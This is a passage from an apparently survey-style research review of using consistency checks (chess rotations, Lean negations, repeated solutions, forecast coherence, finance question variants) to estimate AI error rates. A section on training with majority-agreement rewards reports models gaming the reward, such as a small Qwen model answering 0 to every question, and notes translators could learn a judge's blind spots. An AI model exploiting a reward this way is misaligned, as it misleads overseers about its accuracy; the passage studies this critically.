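An experiment on king, queen and rook against king and queen could fill this gap. The ending has no pawns, so the rotation check applies to each position and its seven copies. Leela also makes enough mistakes in it to measure. The researcher would draw a random sample of positions and run the engine on all eight boards for each one, starting each search afresh. The engine would have to run without tablebases, or it would look up the answers.

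For every board, the researcher would record:

- the engine's evaluation, including its separate chances of a win, a draw and a loss
- the move it chooses
- the true value of the position, and the true value after the chosen move
- the number of legal moves, and how many of them are mistakes
- the number of moves to mate

The first and third items give the evaluation error, and the second and third give the mistake rate. The researcher should report these separately, because only the evaluations must match across the eight boards. If the engine chooses different moves on two copies, both may be winning, so comparing moves is not a sound check. The researcher should also keep the lost positions and those where every move gives the same result, because the evaluation can still be wrong there even though no move can be a mistake.

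Evaluations need their own measure of error, since the true value is always 1, 0 or −1 and an engine's estimate usually lies somewhere in between. An evaluation of 0.5 on all eight boards passes the rotation check, but it is off by at least 0.5 whatever the true result is. The average distance from the true value would capture this. The researcher could also ask how often the result that the engine considers most likely is wrong. (The table and the engine must treat the 50-move rule in the same way, with the move counter set to zero at the start.)

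The most useful number would be the share of errors that come with no violation, since it would show how often the engine repeats a mistake on all eight boards. The same counts would finally give a measured error correlation for a chess engine. Repeating the test with Haque and colleagues' two networks and four search settings would show whether the correlation stays the same as the engine improves. It must stay at least roughly constant for evaluators to convert violation rates into error rates.

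Violations and mistakes could also be correlated simply because both are more common in hard positions. Suppose half the positions are easy, with mistakes in 1% and violations in 2%, and half are hard, with mistakes in 10% and violations in 20%. Suppose violations and mistakes are independent within each half. Over all positions, the mistake rate is then 9.2% with a violation and 5.0% without one. A violation appears to nearly double the risk of a mistake, but only because the positions with violations are mostly hard.

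Anderson and colleagues offer a simple measure of difficulty that the researcher could use to control for this. They studied human play in positions with up to six pieces, using 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by top players. For each position, they counted the legal moves and how many were blunders, defined the same way as Haque and colleagues' mistakes. Among positions with the same number of legal moves, people generally blundered more often when more of the moves were blunders. Difficulty predicted errors much better than the player's rating or the time left on the clock.

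The positions that are hard for an engine may differ from those that are hard for people. With a queen and rook against a pawn, 87% of Stockfish's mistakes in won positions came when the pawn was under attack, and Sadmine and colleagues note that human players seldom miss capturing it. Leela's raw network made more mistakes at distances from mate that few positions share, perhaps because it had seen fewer such examples in training. When Leela used search, its remaining mistakes were mostly in positions where the win was far away. The researcher should therefore compare violations and mistakes among positions with similar numbers of blunders and similar distances to mate.

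A sample of 100,000 positions would be manageable, since it means 800,000 boards, slightly fewer than Haque tested in this ending. Counting one board per position, the raw network would make about 1,900 mistakes at the rates Haque measured, which is enough to divide them by difficulty. With 1,600 nodes, the engine would make only about 28, so testing it at that strength would take a much larger sample.

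## Mathematics with machine-checked answers

In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can supply computed answers, as a tablebase does, but to much harder questions. Once Lean has accepted a proof of a formal statement or of its negation, a researcher can ask a model about that statement in several ways and compare the model's consistency violations with its errors. But many formal statements differ from the mathematics they were meant to express.

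### What Lean certifies

Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, notes in *Lean* that users can also export a proof and check it independently. This is useful because the kernel has had at least one bug that affected its soundness.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, shows what the kernel cannot catch. It gives this formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

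∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake is easy to miss, but Lean would reject any attempted proof, which gives people a chance to notice it.

A wrong translation that happens to be true is more dangerous. *Fyan* describes an exercise about two permutations σ and τ that move no element in common and whose product leaves everything in place. The formal version instead requires each element to be moved by exactly one of them. No such permutations exist, because if the product leaves everything in place, σ undoes τ and moves exactly the same elements. The theorem is therefore true only because nothing satisfies its conditions, and proving it would establish nothing about the exercise.

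In research mathematics, even reading the formal statement can take a lot of work. The formal version of the classification of finite simple groups by the company Axiom depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post mentions no one who claims to have checked all the important ones. According to the post, the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that it has been proved. A proof is good evidence against mistakes like the one with Fermat's Last Theorem, but not against a statement that applies to nothing.

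### A statement and its negation

Lean makes it possible to validate a very simple check. The evaluator asks a model whether a statement S is true and, separately, whether its negation is true. Exactly one answer should be yes. Negating a complicated sentence in English is easy to get wrong, but in Lean the evaluator only has to put a negation sign in front, so the rule holds exactly. (The question has to be whether S is true. If the evaluator asks whether S has a proof, "no" can be the right answer both times, because the axioms leave some statements undecided.)

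Suppose S is a proved theorem. If the model accepts both S and its negation, or rejects both, one answer is wrong and the check finds a violation. If it rejects S and accepts the negation, both answers are wrong, but they are consistent with each other, so the check finds no violation. A model that calls everything true fails the check on every pair, so the negation check, unlike the chess checks, detects a system that always gives the same answer.

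No published study seems to have used Lean proofs to identify wrong answers and then compared those errors with consistency violations. A researcher could run a small study with existing material. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains 50 theorems from a leading journal, and AI systems had proved 40 of them by 2 October 2026. Adding the negations of those 40 would give 80 statements known to be true or false, half of them true. Models may recognise published theorems, so the researcher would also need unfamiliar ones.

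Trying to prove the negation could also reveal wrong translations. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a Lean library for statistical learning theory, reports three false goals that an AI agent missed in several rounds of reviewing its own statements. One used a rectangle to bound the area under a non-monotone curve from above. The agent kept leaving the proofs unfinished and suggesting bigger rewrites, and only a person who constructed counterexamples saw that the goals were false. The paper recommends rechecking a statement whenever an agent repeatedly fails to prove it.

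### Agreement among repeated solutions

A model that solves the same problem several times should reach the same answer each time. Researchers often use this rule both to test the model and to choose an answer by taking the most common one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an early example on grade-school word problems, where Google's PaLM answered 56.5% correctly with one solution per problem and 74.4% with a majority vote over 40 solutions.

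Voting works well when wrong answers are scattered. If a model is right 30% of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, the right answer will win a large enough vote, even though most pairs of solutions will disagree. But if one wrong answer is more common than the right one, a larger vote is more likely to choose the wrong answer. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found this with small models on hard science problems, and the level of agreement did not show which problems were affected.

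These studies compare the final answer with an answer key. This is a weaker test than machine-checking the solution, because a model can reach the right number by guessing or by assuming a symmetry without justifying it. *Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning* (2025) therefore adds a set of olympiad problems that the model must solve by writing a proof in Lean, which rejects unjustified steps.

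Repeated reviews of a written proof can also agree and be wrong. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-6 Pro drafted a manuscript on a 2022 conjecture, then repaired it after a reviewing system called OSVerify found a major error. Three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong with the repaired version, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. The three reviews that missed it all used OpenAI products, so their agreement was probably weaker evidence than three independent opinions would have been.

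### Training on agreement alone

Some researchers go further and train models to give consistent answers. The model answers a question many times, and each answer that matches the majority earns a reward, whether or not it is correct. If the questions have known solutions, the researchers can measure agreement and accuracy separately.

Accuracy often rises at first. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) cites earlier work in which models improved after training on their own majority answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes runs that improved and then collapsed as the model learned to exploit the reward.

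*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) explains both outcomes by showing that training on the majority answer pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1. Suppose this happens separately for each of ten yes/no questions. If the model starts with a 60% chance of being right on six of them and a 30% chance on the other four, its average accuracy is 48%. After training, it always answers the first six correctly and the other four incorrectly, so its accuracy rises to 60%. If it instead starts at 40% on six questions and 90% on four, its accuracy falls from 60% to 40%. In both cases, agreement reaches 100% and a check on repeated answers finds no violations.

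Chance also affects the result, because the reward depends on which answers the model samples. *The Race Is Decided Early!* treats training as a race between the leading answers and treats the outcome of that race as random, even when each training step is small. A right answer that starts slightly ahead can therefore lose.

In a milder case, agreement keeps rising but accuracy does not. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. With the majority reward, agreement rose much faster than with training on the true answers and soon reached its limit, while accuracy levelled off at around step 125.

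The worst collapses spread across questions, which *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* does not explain by itself because its result concerns one question at a time. A model can also maximise agreement by giving the same answer to everything, which is easier than solving the problems. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows an even smaller Qwen model doing this after 846 steps on science questions. It correctly calculated that a sucrose solution needed 68.4 g of sucrose but gave 0 as its final answer, and it also gave 0 for the maximum speed of a wheel. Every sampled answer matched, so it received the full reward. In one run in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), the model's most likely answer was the same letter for every multiple-choice question, and its accuracy was 12%.

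The survey lists several remedies, such as rewarding agreement across related questions or stepping in when the right answer seems to be disappearing from the votes, but notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers. *JURY-RL* (2026) uses the vote only to propose an answer and a Lean proof to decide whether to accept it. A language model still has to judge whether the formal problem matches the text, so part of the difficulty moves to translating the problem into Lean.

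This kind of training also invalidates earlier measurements of how violations relate to errors. As agreement approaches 100%, the error correlation approaches 1 and the violation rate approaches zero, whatever the error rate. Residual minimisation had a similar effect in the robot tasks, where it reduced the mismatch between estimates without making them accurate.

### Several formal versions of one statement

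If a model translates the same theorem into Lean twice, the two versions should be equivalent, and Lean can sometimes prove that they are. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) used such proofs to test GPT-5.2 as a judge of translations by two models. In ten cases, GPT-5.2 accepted one model's version and rejected the other's, and Lean proved the two versions equivalent in nine of them. One pair was identical word for word, but GPT-5.2 gave one copy a grade of 10 and the other a 2. The study's review found no translation errors in the nine rejected versions, so GPT-5.2 was wrong to reject them.

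The kind of equivalence proof matters. Any two true statements are equivalent in the logical sense, so Fermat's Last Theorem is equivalent to 1 + 1 = 2. *Beyond Compilation* reduces this problem by using proofs that unfold definitions or match hypotheses and conclusions directly. Even then, different verdicts on two equivalent versions prove an error only if "faithful" means "equivalent". Someone who also requires the formal version to have the same hypotheses as the text could reasonably accept one and reject the other. (The identical pair is an error on any definition.)

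Failing to prove equivalence is much weaker evidence. A widely used program called BEq+ tries to prove each version from the other. *Fyan* reports that renaming a structure in an otherwise identical copy can make BEq+ fail. This affects many comparisons in FormalTCS, a benchmark of theorems from computer science, because 91 of its 143 reference versions declare structures or similar types of their own. BEq+ also could not match two versions of a statement about averages, although a separate Lean proof showed they were equivalent. If an evaluator counted these failures as violations, the violation rate would partly reflect the limits of BEq+.

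Translations can also agree and all be wrong. One textbook exercise concerns ideals in the ring of 2 × 2 real matrices, where "ideal" means a two-sided ideal. In Lean, `Ideal` means a left ideal, and the exercise's conclusion is false for left ideals. A model that translates the exercise five times will probably use `Ideal` each time, so the five versions will match.

Judges can also share errors with the systems they evaluate. *MathForm* (2026) gives a language-model judge the same prompt for selecting training data, rewarding the translator and evaluating it afterwards. If the judge consistently overlooks some kind of mistake, the translator can learn to make it and still score well.

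### When the ground truth is at fault

To measure how often translations are wrong, researchers need labels from people who have compared the formal version with the text. *Fyan* shows how much can depend on these labels. It compares two methods that use the same language model on 300 Lean translations of textbook and competition problems, half of which experts had labelled faithful and half unfaithful. The first method, a direct judge, reads the text and the Lean statement and gives a verdict. The second, an audit, splits the text and the Lean statement into objects, hypotheses and conclusions, asks the model to pair the parts, and computes the verdict from the pairs with ordinary code.

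The audit flagged 39 translations that the experts had called faithful, and the direct judge flagged 8 such translations. The developers then re-examined all 300 translations. Claude Opus 5.5 first classified each one without seeing the labels or either method's verdict, and the developers confirmed every classification. They agreed with the audit on 29 of the 39. They also found 27 other translations labeled faithful that didn't meet their criterion, which allows only conversions that a reader sees at a glance.

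| Labels | Direct judge, correct | Audit, correct | Direct judge, false alarms | Audit, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.3% | 80.7% | 8 | 39 |
| Re-verified | 75.0% | 81.3% | 0 | 10 |

The new labels reverse the ranking of the two methods, but only under the strict criterion. Of the 56 relabelled translations, 36 are equivalent to the text, though showing this takes some work, 12 rely on a reading or assumption that the text doesn't state, and only 8 are not equivalent at all. If we relabel just those 8, the direct judge stays ahead, with at least 257 correct verdicts compared with at most 250 for the audit. The developers also built the audit around the criterion they used for relabelling, although the direct judge's instructions contain the same criterion.

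Expert review also misses more obvious mistakes. The *Annals* dataset's creators wrote and reviewed its 50 statements by hand, then asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to look for errors. The models found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In 7 other cases, the published theorem was itself false as written because the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. The creators fixed all of these before release. They also report that FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 formal statements, has already had 511 corrections of this kind.

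A researcher who validates a consistency check against such labels should therefore recheck the label when a violation seems to be a false alarm. Rechecking a sample of the cases without violations is also worthwhile, because otherwise the corrections will mostly favour the check.

### Only settled statements have answers

Even with perfect translations, the researcher can score a model only on statements that somebody has proved or refuted, which are probably easier than the rest. Suppose provers settle 600 of 1,000 statements, and a model misjudges 5% of those and 30% of the other 400. The measured error rate is 5%, but the rate across all 1,000 is 15%. The error correlation may also differ between the two groups, so a method for estimating errors from violations that works on the settled statements could fail on the unsettled ones.

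The bias is worse when the model under test also supplies the proofs. A model that can prove a statement is unlikely to call it false, so this procedure selects questions the model gets right. The researcher should use proofs from people or other systems, and report how many statements remain unsettled. The researcher can also record the model's verdicts on open problems and score them as proofs arrive. This prevents the model from knowing the result in advance, but it still leaves out problems that nobody solves.

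### OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that OpenAI is also publishing Lean versions of many of the proofs. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. The release is one of the largest collections of machine-checked research mathematics by a single model, so it is an obvious candidate for testing consistency checks.

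According to Xena, the Lean code for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper concerns a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is a corollary from the same paper. Someone would also have to compare the remaining formal statements with the papers. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math*, four days after the release, that nobody had yet done this, and a month later Xena reported that researchers had still not done so systematically.

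A written proof can differ from its formal version even when both state the same theorem. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites a preprint in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue that parts of OpenAI's written proof on the Navier–Stokes equations do not correspond to its Lean code. They do not conclude that the written proof is wrong, but a researcher grading written arguments can't assume that Lean has checked each step.

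The release also contains too few known errors. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The three papers therefore count as only one independent mistake, and comparing them with one another might not have revealed it, since they shared the construction. None of the three had Lean code, so the Lean-checked results contain no known errors to compare with consistency violations.

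Inserting mistakes into correct papers would provide more errors, but *K2-Horizon* (2026) notes that this can produce mistakes that would not arise in practice.

No one can work out the model's error rate from the release either. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published results on 9% of them. Leech and colleagues report that only ten results came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. To measure whether agreement predicts correctness, a researcher would need the repeated attempts at each problem, including those that led to unpublished answers.

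The manuscripts are more promising as a source of questions for other models. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, so the collection includes both refuted and proved conjectures. A researcher could select the results whose Lean code proves the main theorem, confirm that the formal statement matches the paper, and ask models from before October 2026 about each original conjecture and its negation. This would provide the missing comparison for negation checks on research-level questions, but only for problems that OpenAI's model could solve.

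## Forecasts whose outcomes are now known

Researchers can use forecasts to validate a consistency check on the kind of question people want to use it for. They can count each system's violations on the day it makes its forecasts and, once the outcomes are known, test whether the systems with more violations were less accurate.

Researchers usually test models on past events instead of waiting for outcomes. The events must come after the model's training data ends, since the model may otherwise have read about the outcome. Paleka and colleagues used such events from the summer of 2024 in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*.

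### Violations as guaranteed profit

Fluri and colleagues measured violations differently for each forecasting rule, which made violations of different rules hard to compare. Paleka and colleagues instead treat the forecasts as prices in a betting market. If a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance and its negation a 60% chance, a bettor can trade on both and profit whatever happens. They measure the size of the violation as the largest profit the bettor can guarantee.

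The profit would be unlimited if the prices never moved, so the definition uses a market whose prices change as the bettor trades. Moving the price of an event from a to p earns ln(p/a) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − a)) if it does not. (A negative number is a loss.) For an event with forecast a and its negation with forecast b, the best guaranteed profit is

V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

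With a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, this gives

V = −2 ln(√0.2 + √0.3) ≈ −2 ln(0.995) ≈ 0.01.

The bettor gets this profit by moving the two prices to about 45% and 55%. If the event happens, the bettor loses 10.6 cents on the first market and gains 11.7 cents on the second. If it does not happen, the bettor gains 9.6 cents on the first and loses 8.6 cents on the second. Either way the profit is about one cent, and Paleka and colleagues count a violation when the profit is above that level.

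Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but their violation is about 0.057, nearly six times as large. The first forecast implies an 11% chance that the event will not happen, while the second gives a 1% chance. The disagreement between 11% and 1% is bigger than the one between 50% and 60%.

The bettor's final prices are also a corrected set of forecasts. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes the violation as the improvement in logarithmic score that someone correcting the forecasts could guarantee. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A violation of 0.01 therefore proves that the total score on the two questions could have been at least 0.01 better. Like the minimum error rates derived earlier, this guaranteed improvement can be a small part of the real error.

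Paleka and colleagues also use a statistical measure that compares each gap with the random variation of a forecaster estimating every probability from a limited number of simulated outcomes.

### Violations and Brier scores in 2024

The researchers took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and used a language model to generate 1,000 more from news articles. They then used GPT-4o to combine these into groups of related questions covering ten rules. For example, it might join two questions into one about whether both events will happen. The researchers used another model call to reject groups that did not fit their rule.

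The 15 forecasters used eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, some with and without written reasoning. Most forecasters answered 500 groups of questions per rule. Paleka and colleagues calculated the correlation across forecasters between average violation and Brier score. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. The table gives the correlations for the betting measure.

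| Rule | What the forecasts must satisfy | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and not-P sum to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of P get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, P is no more likely than Q | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And–or | P plus Q equals "P or Q" plus "P and Q" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | "P and Q" stays within the limits set by P and Q | 0.68 | 0.54 |
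| Or | "P or Q" stays within the limits set by P and Q | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | "P or Q" equals P plus "Q but not P" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | The same for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P equals its average over Q happening and not happening | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

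The conditional rule did well on both sets of questions, but negation, the simplest rule, did not. On news questions, forecasters with fewer negation violations tended to be less accurate. The statistical measure gave higher correlations for all ten rules together (0.85 and 0.66), but its correlation for negation on news questions was still slightly negative (−0.13).

One possible explanation is that only some rules penalise hedging. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything satisfies seven of the ten rules. It fails the conditional rule, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5, and also fails the "but" and double conditional rules. On news questions, these three rules had the highest correlations with the Brier score. They may work partly because they penalise models that stay close to 50% when the evidence supports a more confident answer. Paleka and colleagues did not test this explanation,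 and it fits the market questions less well, where the "but" rule had a correlation of only 0.20.

### How much the correlations show

The correlations come from at most 14 forecasters, because at least one of the 15 dropped out of the analysis. Even with 14 independent forecasters, a measured correlation of 0.60 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.10 to 0.86, and these forecasters were not independent, because several used the same model with a different prompt. The 0.92 is the highest of 40 correlations (ten rules, two measures and two sets of questions), so it probably overstates how well the conditional rule would do on new data. The 0.71 on news questions is a more cautious estimate.

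Paleka and colleagues excluded forecasters with a Brier score above 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. They did this to avoid favouring their own hypothesis, since very poor forecasters are likely to be inconsistent too and would have raised the correlation. But an evaluator cannot exclude these forecasters when the questions have no answers yet. A confident, coherent forecaster that was worse than chance could therefore score well on the consistency checks, even though the validation left out such forecasters.

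General ability might also explain much of the correlation, since a more capable model may be both more consistent and better at forecasting. Paleka and colleagues compared the forecasters' Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, an old multiple-choice exam on academic subjects that has no forecasting questions. The correlations were 0.55 for market questions and 0.38 for news questions, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for consistency on the betting measure, which required thousands of forecasts.

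How much consistency checks add to the exam depends on how closely violations and exam errors are correlated. If that correlation were 0.8, for instance, controlling for exam errors would reduce the correlation between violations and Brier scores on market questions from 0.62 to about 0.36. This matters a lot to someone who hopes to make a forecaster more accurate by making it more consistent, but not to someone who only wants to rank forecasters, because a ranking can be right whatever produces it.

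One weakness of the Brier score as a measure of accuracy is that it gives little reward for predicting rare events well. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions that have a 50% base rate and 50 about rare events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who always gives the base rate has an expected Brier score of about 0.149. Foreseeing every rare event perfectly would improve this only to 0.125, and a modest improvement on the other 50 questions would help just as much. The betting measure, by contrast, gives extra weight to disagreements about very likely or very unlikely events. *Pitfalls* recommends also reporting the logarithmic score, which would be a more natural comparison for a violation measure built on logarithms.

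### Correcting forecasts without outcomes

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues tried to make GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more consistent by changing the prompt. They told the model to write the opposite question first and then answer both together. For GPT-4, the share of negation pairs whose probabilities summed to more than 20 points above or below 100% fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But large paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and violations of Bayes' rule, which relates two conditional probabilities, rose from 58.8% to 68.6%. A prompt designed to reduce paraphrase violations failed to do so. Because the questions were about future events, the researchers could not measure how the prompts affected accuracy.

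Paleka and colleagues could also test accuracy. Their ArbitrageForecaster gets a base model's forecasts for the original question and some related ones, calculates the bettor's final prices, and returns the price for the original question as its forecast. It can also repeat the process on its corrected forecasts. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's results on news questions before correction and after four rounds.

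| Rules used for correction | Violation of those rules | Average violation, all ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

The targeted violations fell every time, but the forecasts became less accurate in both cases that involved negation. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method does not reliably improve accuracy.

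The bettor's guarantee does not prevent this because it covers the total score on the original and related questions, while ArbitrageForecaster returns only the forecast for the original. If the model forecasts the negated question less accurately, the correction moves a good forecast toward a bad one. Later evidence supports this explanation. When Yuan, Alur and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 in 2026, its Brier score was 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their negations, although a consistent forecaster gets the same score on both.

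The average violation across all ten rules was a better guide to accuracy than violation of the targeted rule. It rose in the two cases where accuracy got worse and fell in the two where accuracy improved. After correction for negation, violations of the conditional rule more than doubled, from 0.062 to 0.131. These results come from only four experiments on one model, but they suggest that an evaluator should keep some rules out of the correction and use them to test the result. Paleka and colleagues also propose a separate system that would search for new checks the forecaster is likely to fail, so that the forecaster can't adapt to a fixed list.

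### Training with outcomes

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) is the most successful attempt to improve both consistency and accuracy. It starts with a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Winning by at least 5% implies winning by at least 1%, so at least one of the forecasts is wrong. The smallest change that removes the inconsistency sets both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, this improves the second forecast but worsens the first, which was correct. The numbers alone are not enough to tell which forecast to change, but the reasoning behind them might be.

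Their method has three steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 writes related questions for each original one, such as its negation, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a series of increasingly broad events.
2. GPT-5.1 searches the web and answers each question separately, giving a probability and its reasons.
3. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reads all the questions, probabilities and reasons in the group and produces revised forecasts.

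The researchers trained the smaller model to reduce three quantities with roughly equal weight: the Brier score on original questions whose outcomes were known, the violations within each group, and the distance from GPT-5.1's forecasts. The rules appear to be reliable, since the researchers inspected 150 of the generated groups by hand and found none that broke its intended relationship.

The method was tested on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that regularly publishes new forecasting questions. All of them appeared after the smaller model's release. The Brier score fell from 0.152 to 0.138, an improvement of about 9%, and violations fell by 82% to 90%, depending on the rule.

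Yuan and colleagues also tested versions of the method with parts removed, along with several simpler methods, and the results give reason to doubt that consistency made the forecasts more accurate. The table shows how much each one changed the Brier score and the violations of rules that certain probabilities must sum to one. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Enforces or rewards the rules? | Violations | Brier score |
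|---|---|---|---|
| Training without the penalty for violations | No | −52% | −9.7% |
| Training on ten runs of the same question | No | −58% | −8.9% |
| Averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 | No | −42% | −6.6% |
| GPT-5.1 in place of the trained model | No | −18% | −5.8% |
| Moving forecasts towards the group's average | No | −3% | −0.9% |
| Moving forecasts towards 0 or 1 | No | +28% | +1.7% |
| Full method | Yes | −86% | −9.3% |
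| Full method without GPT-5.1's reasons | Yes | −82% | −2.7% |
| Smallest change that removes all violations | Yes | −100% | −2.8% |
| Telling GPT-5.1 to make the group consistent | Yes | −100% | +4.0% |

Removing the penalty for violations left the Brier score practically unchanged, so the penalty did not cause the gain in accuracy. Removing the reasons eliminated most of the gain. The method therefore seems to succeed where ArbitrageForecaster failed because it learns from real outcomes and uses the evidence behind each forecast. Averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 gave a Brier score not significantly worse than the full method's. The penalty does make forecasts more consistent without measurably reducing accuracy, which is useful to anyone who has to make decisions from several related forecasts.

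The table also shows how optimising for a measure weakens it as a test. Among the six methods that do not enforce or reward the rules, ranking by violations matches ranking by Brier score, except that the top two are swapped. Among the four that do, violations are almost no guide to accuracy. Two of these four remove every violation, but one makes the forecasts more accurate and the other less. Training on majority agreement in mathematics similarly broke the link between agreement and accuracy. The six-method comparison is weak evidence on its own, because every method starts from the same forecasts and some of the differences in Brier score are small.

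*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) approached the relationship from the opposite direction. It trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with rewards based on forecasting outcomes, and ran Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks before and after. Violations fell by 15% overall on the betting measure and by 4% on the statistical one. They fell by 75% on the "and" rule and 67% on the consequence rule, but negation violations rose by 46%. Checking only negation would have suggested that the training had made the model worse.

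### Forecasters in 2026

AI forecasting has improved greatly since the models used in the 2023 and 2024 experiments. Metaculus runs a regular tournament between AI forecasting bots and a team of ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot.

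Results on ForecastBench are similar. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the accuracy of several AI systems is statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. In 2026, an AI system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast for the first time on questions from prediction markets. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on statistical extrapolation.

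These changes make the 2024 correlations a less useful guide to current systems. The forecasters in that study ranged from small open models to the best commercial ones, and checks detect large differences in ability more easily. Evaluators now often want to compare several strong systems with similar accuracy. In the chess tests of six language models, the checks separated the two weakest from the rest but did not reliably rank the top four, and the same could happen with forecasters.

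No one appears to have repeated the 2024 comparison with current forecasters. The closest study is *Latent Coherence* (2026), which tests seven frontier models on the law of total probability, the rule that Paleka and colleagues call expected evidence. Three of its four families of questions are synthetic and have exact answers, so it can compare incoherence with accuracy. It also separates the effect of rewording a question from incoherence that persists across rewordings, which is useful because the two problems need different remedies. It finds that models that reason at greater length are not more coherent. But synthetic probability problems are not forecasts of real events, and expected evidence was among the weakest rules in the 2024 comparison, with correlations of 0.20 and −0.11.

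The Metaculus tournament would be a good place to repeat this study properly. It had 274 bots in summer 2026, and its questions resolve within months. The organisers could add negations, conditional questions and combinations of existing questions, then compare each bot's consistency violations with its accuracy. With 274 independent forecasters, a measured correlation of 0.60 would imply a true value between about 0.52 and 0.67. The uncertainty would be greater in practice, since many bots probably use the same underlying models. Researchers should also ask developers whether they trained or prompted their bots for consistency, and analyse any such bots separately.

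Paleka and colleagues also prepared a long-term benchmark of 3,000 groups built from 900 questions that resolve by 2028. Anyone who records a system's answers now can measure its violations immediately and its accuracy once the questions resolve.

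## Whether violations pick out individual wrong answers

Violation rates partly indicated which forecasters were more accurate, but someone who has already chosen a system needs to know which of its answers to distrust. Even a check that ranks systems well may not identify those answers, because a filter that discards inconsistent answers keeps every error that the compared answers share.

### Consistent errors on finance questions

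Zhang and colleagues measured how many errors such a filter misses. They took 200 questions from each of four sets: two levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams, the Chartered Market Technician (CMT) exams, and FinQA, which asks for calculations from financial tables. They changed each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it, translating it, shuffling the options or adding irrelevant text. For each kind of change, GPT 5.5 or Claude Opus 4.5 answered the original question and three variants. (One kind reverses the meaning of the question, so there a consistent model has to change its answer.)

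Each set of answers received a consistency score from 0 (all different) to 1 (all the same). The table splits the 23,170 results at 0.8, a standard threshold for such filters.

| | Correct | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of 0.8 or more | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Consistency below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

Inconsistent answers were almost six times as likely to be wrong as consistent ones. But only a tenth of the answers were inconsistent, so 60% of the errors were in consistent answers. In 77.7% of those errors, the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

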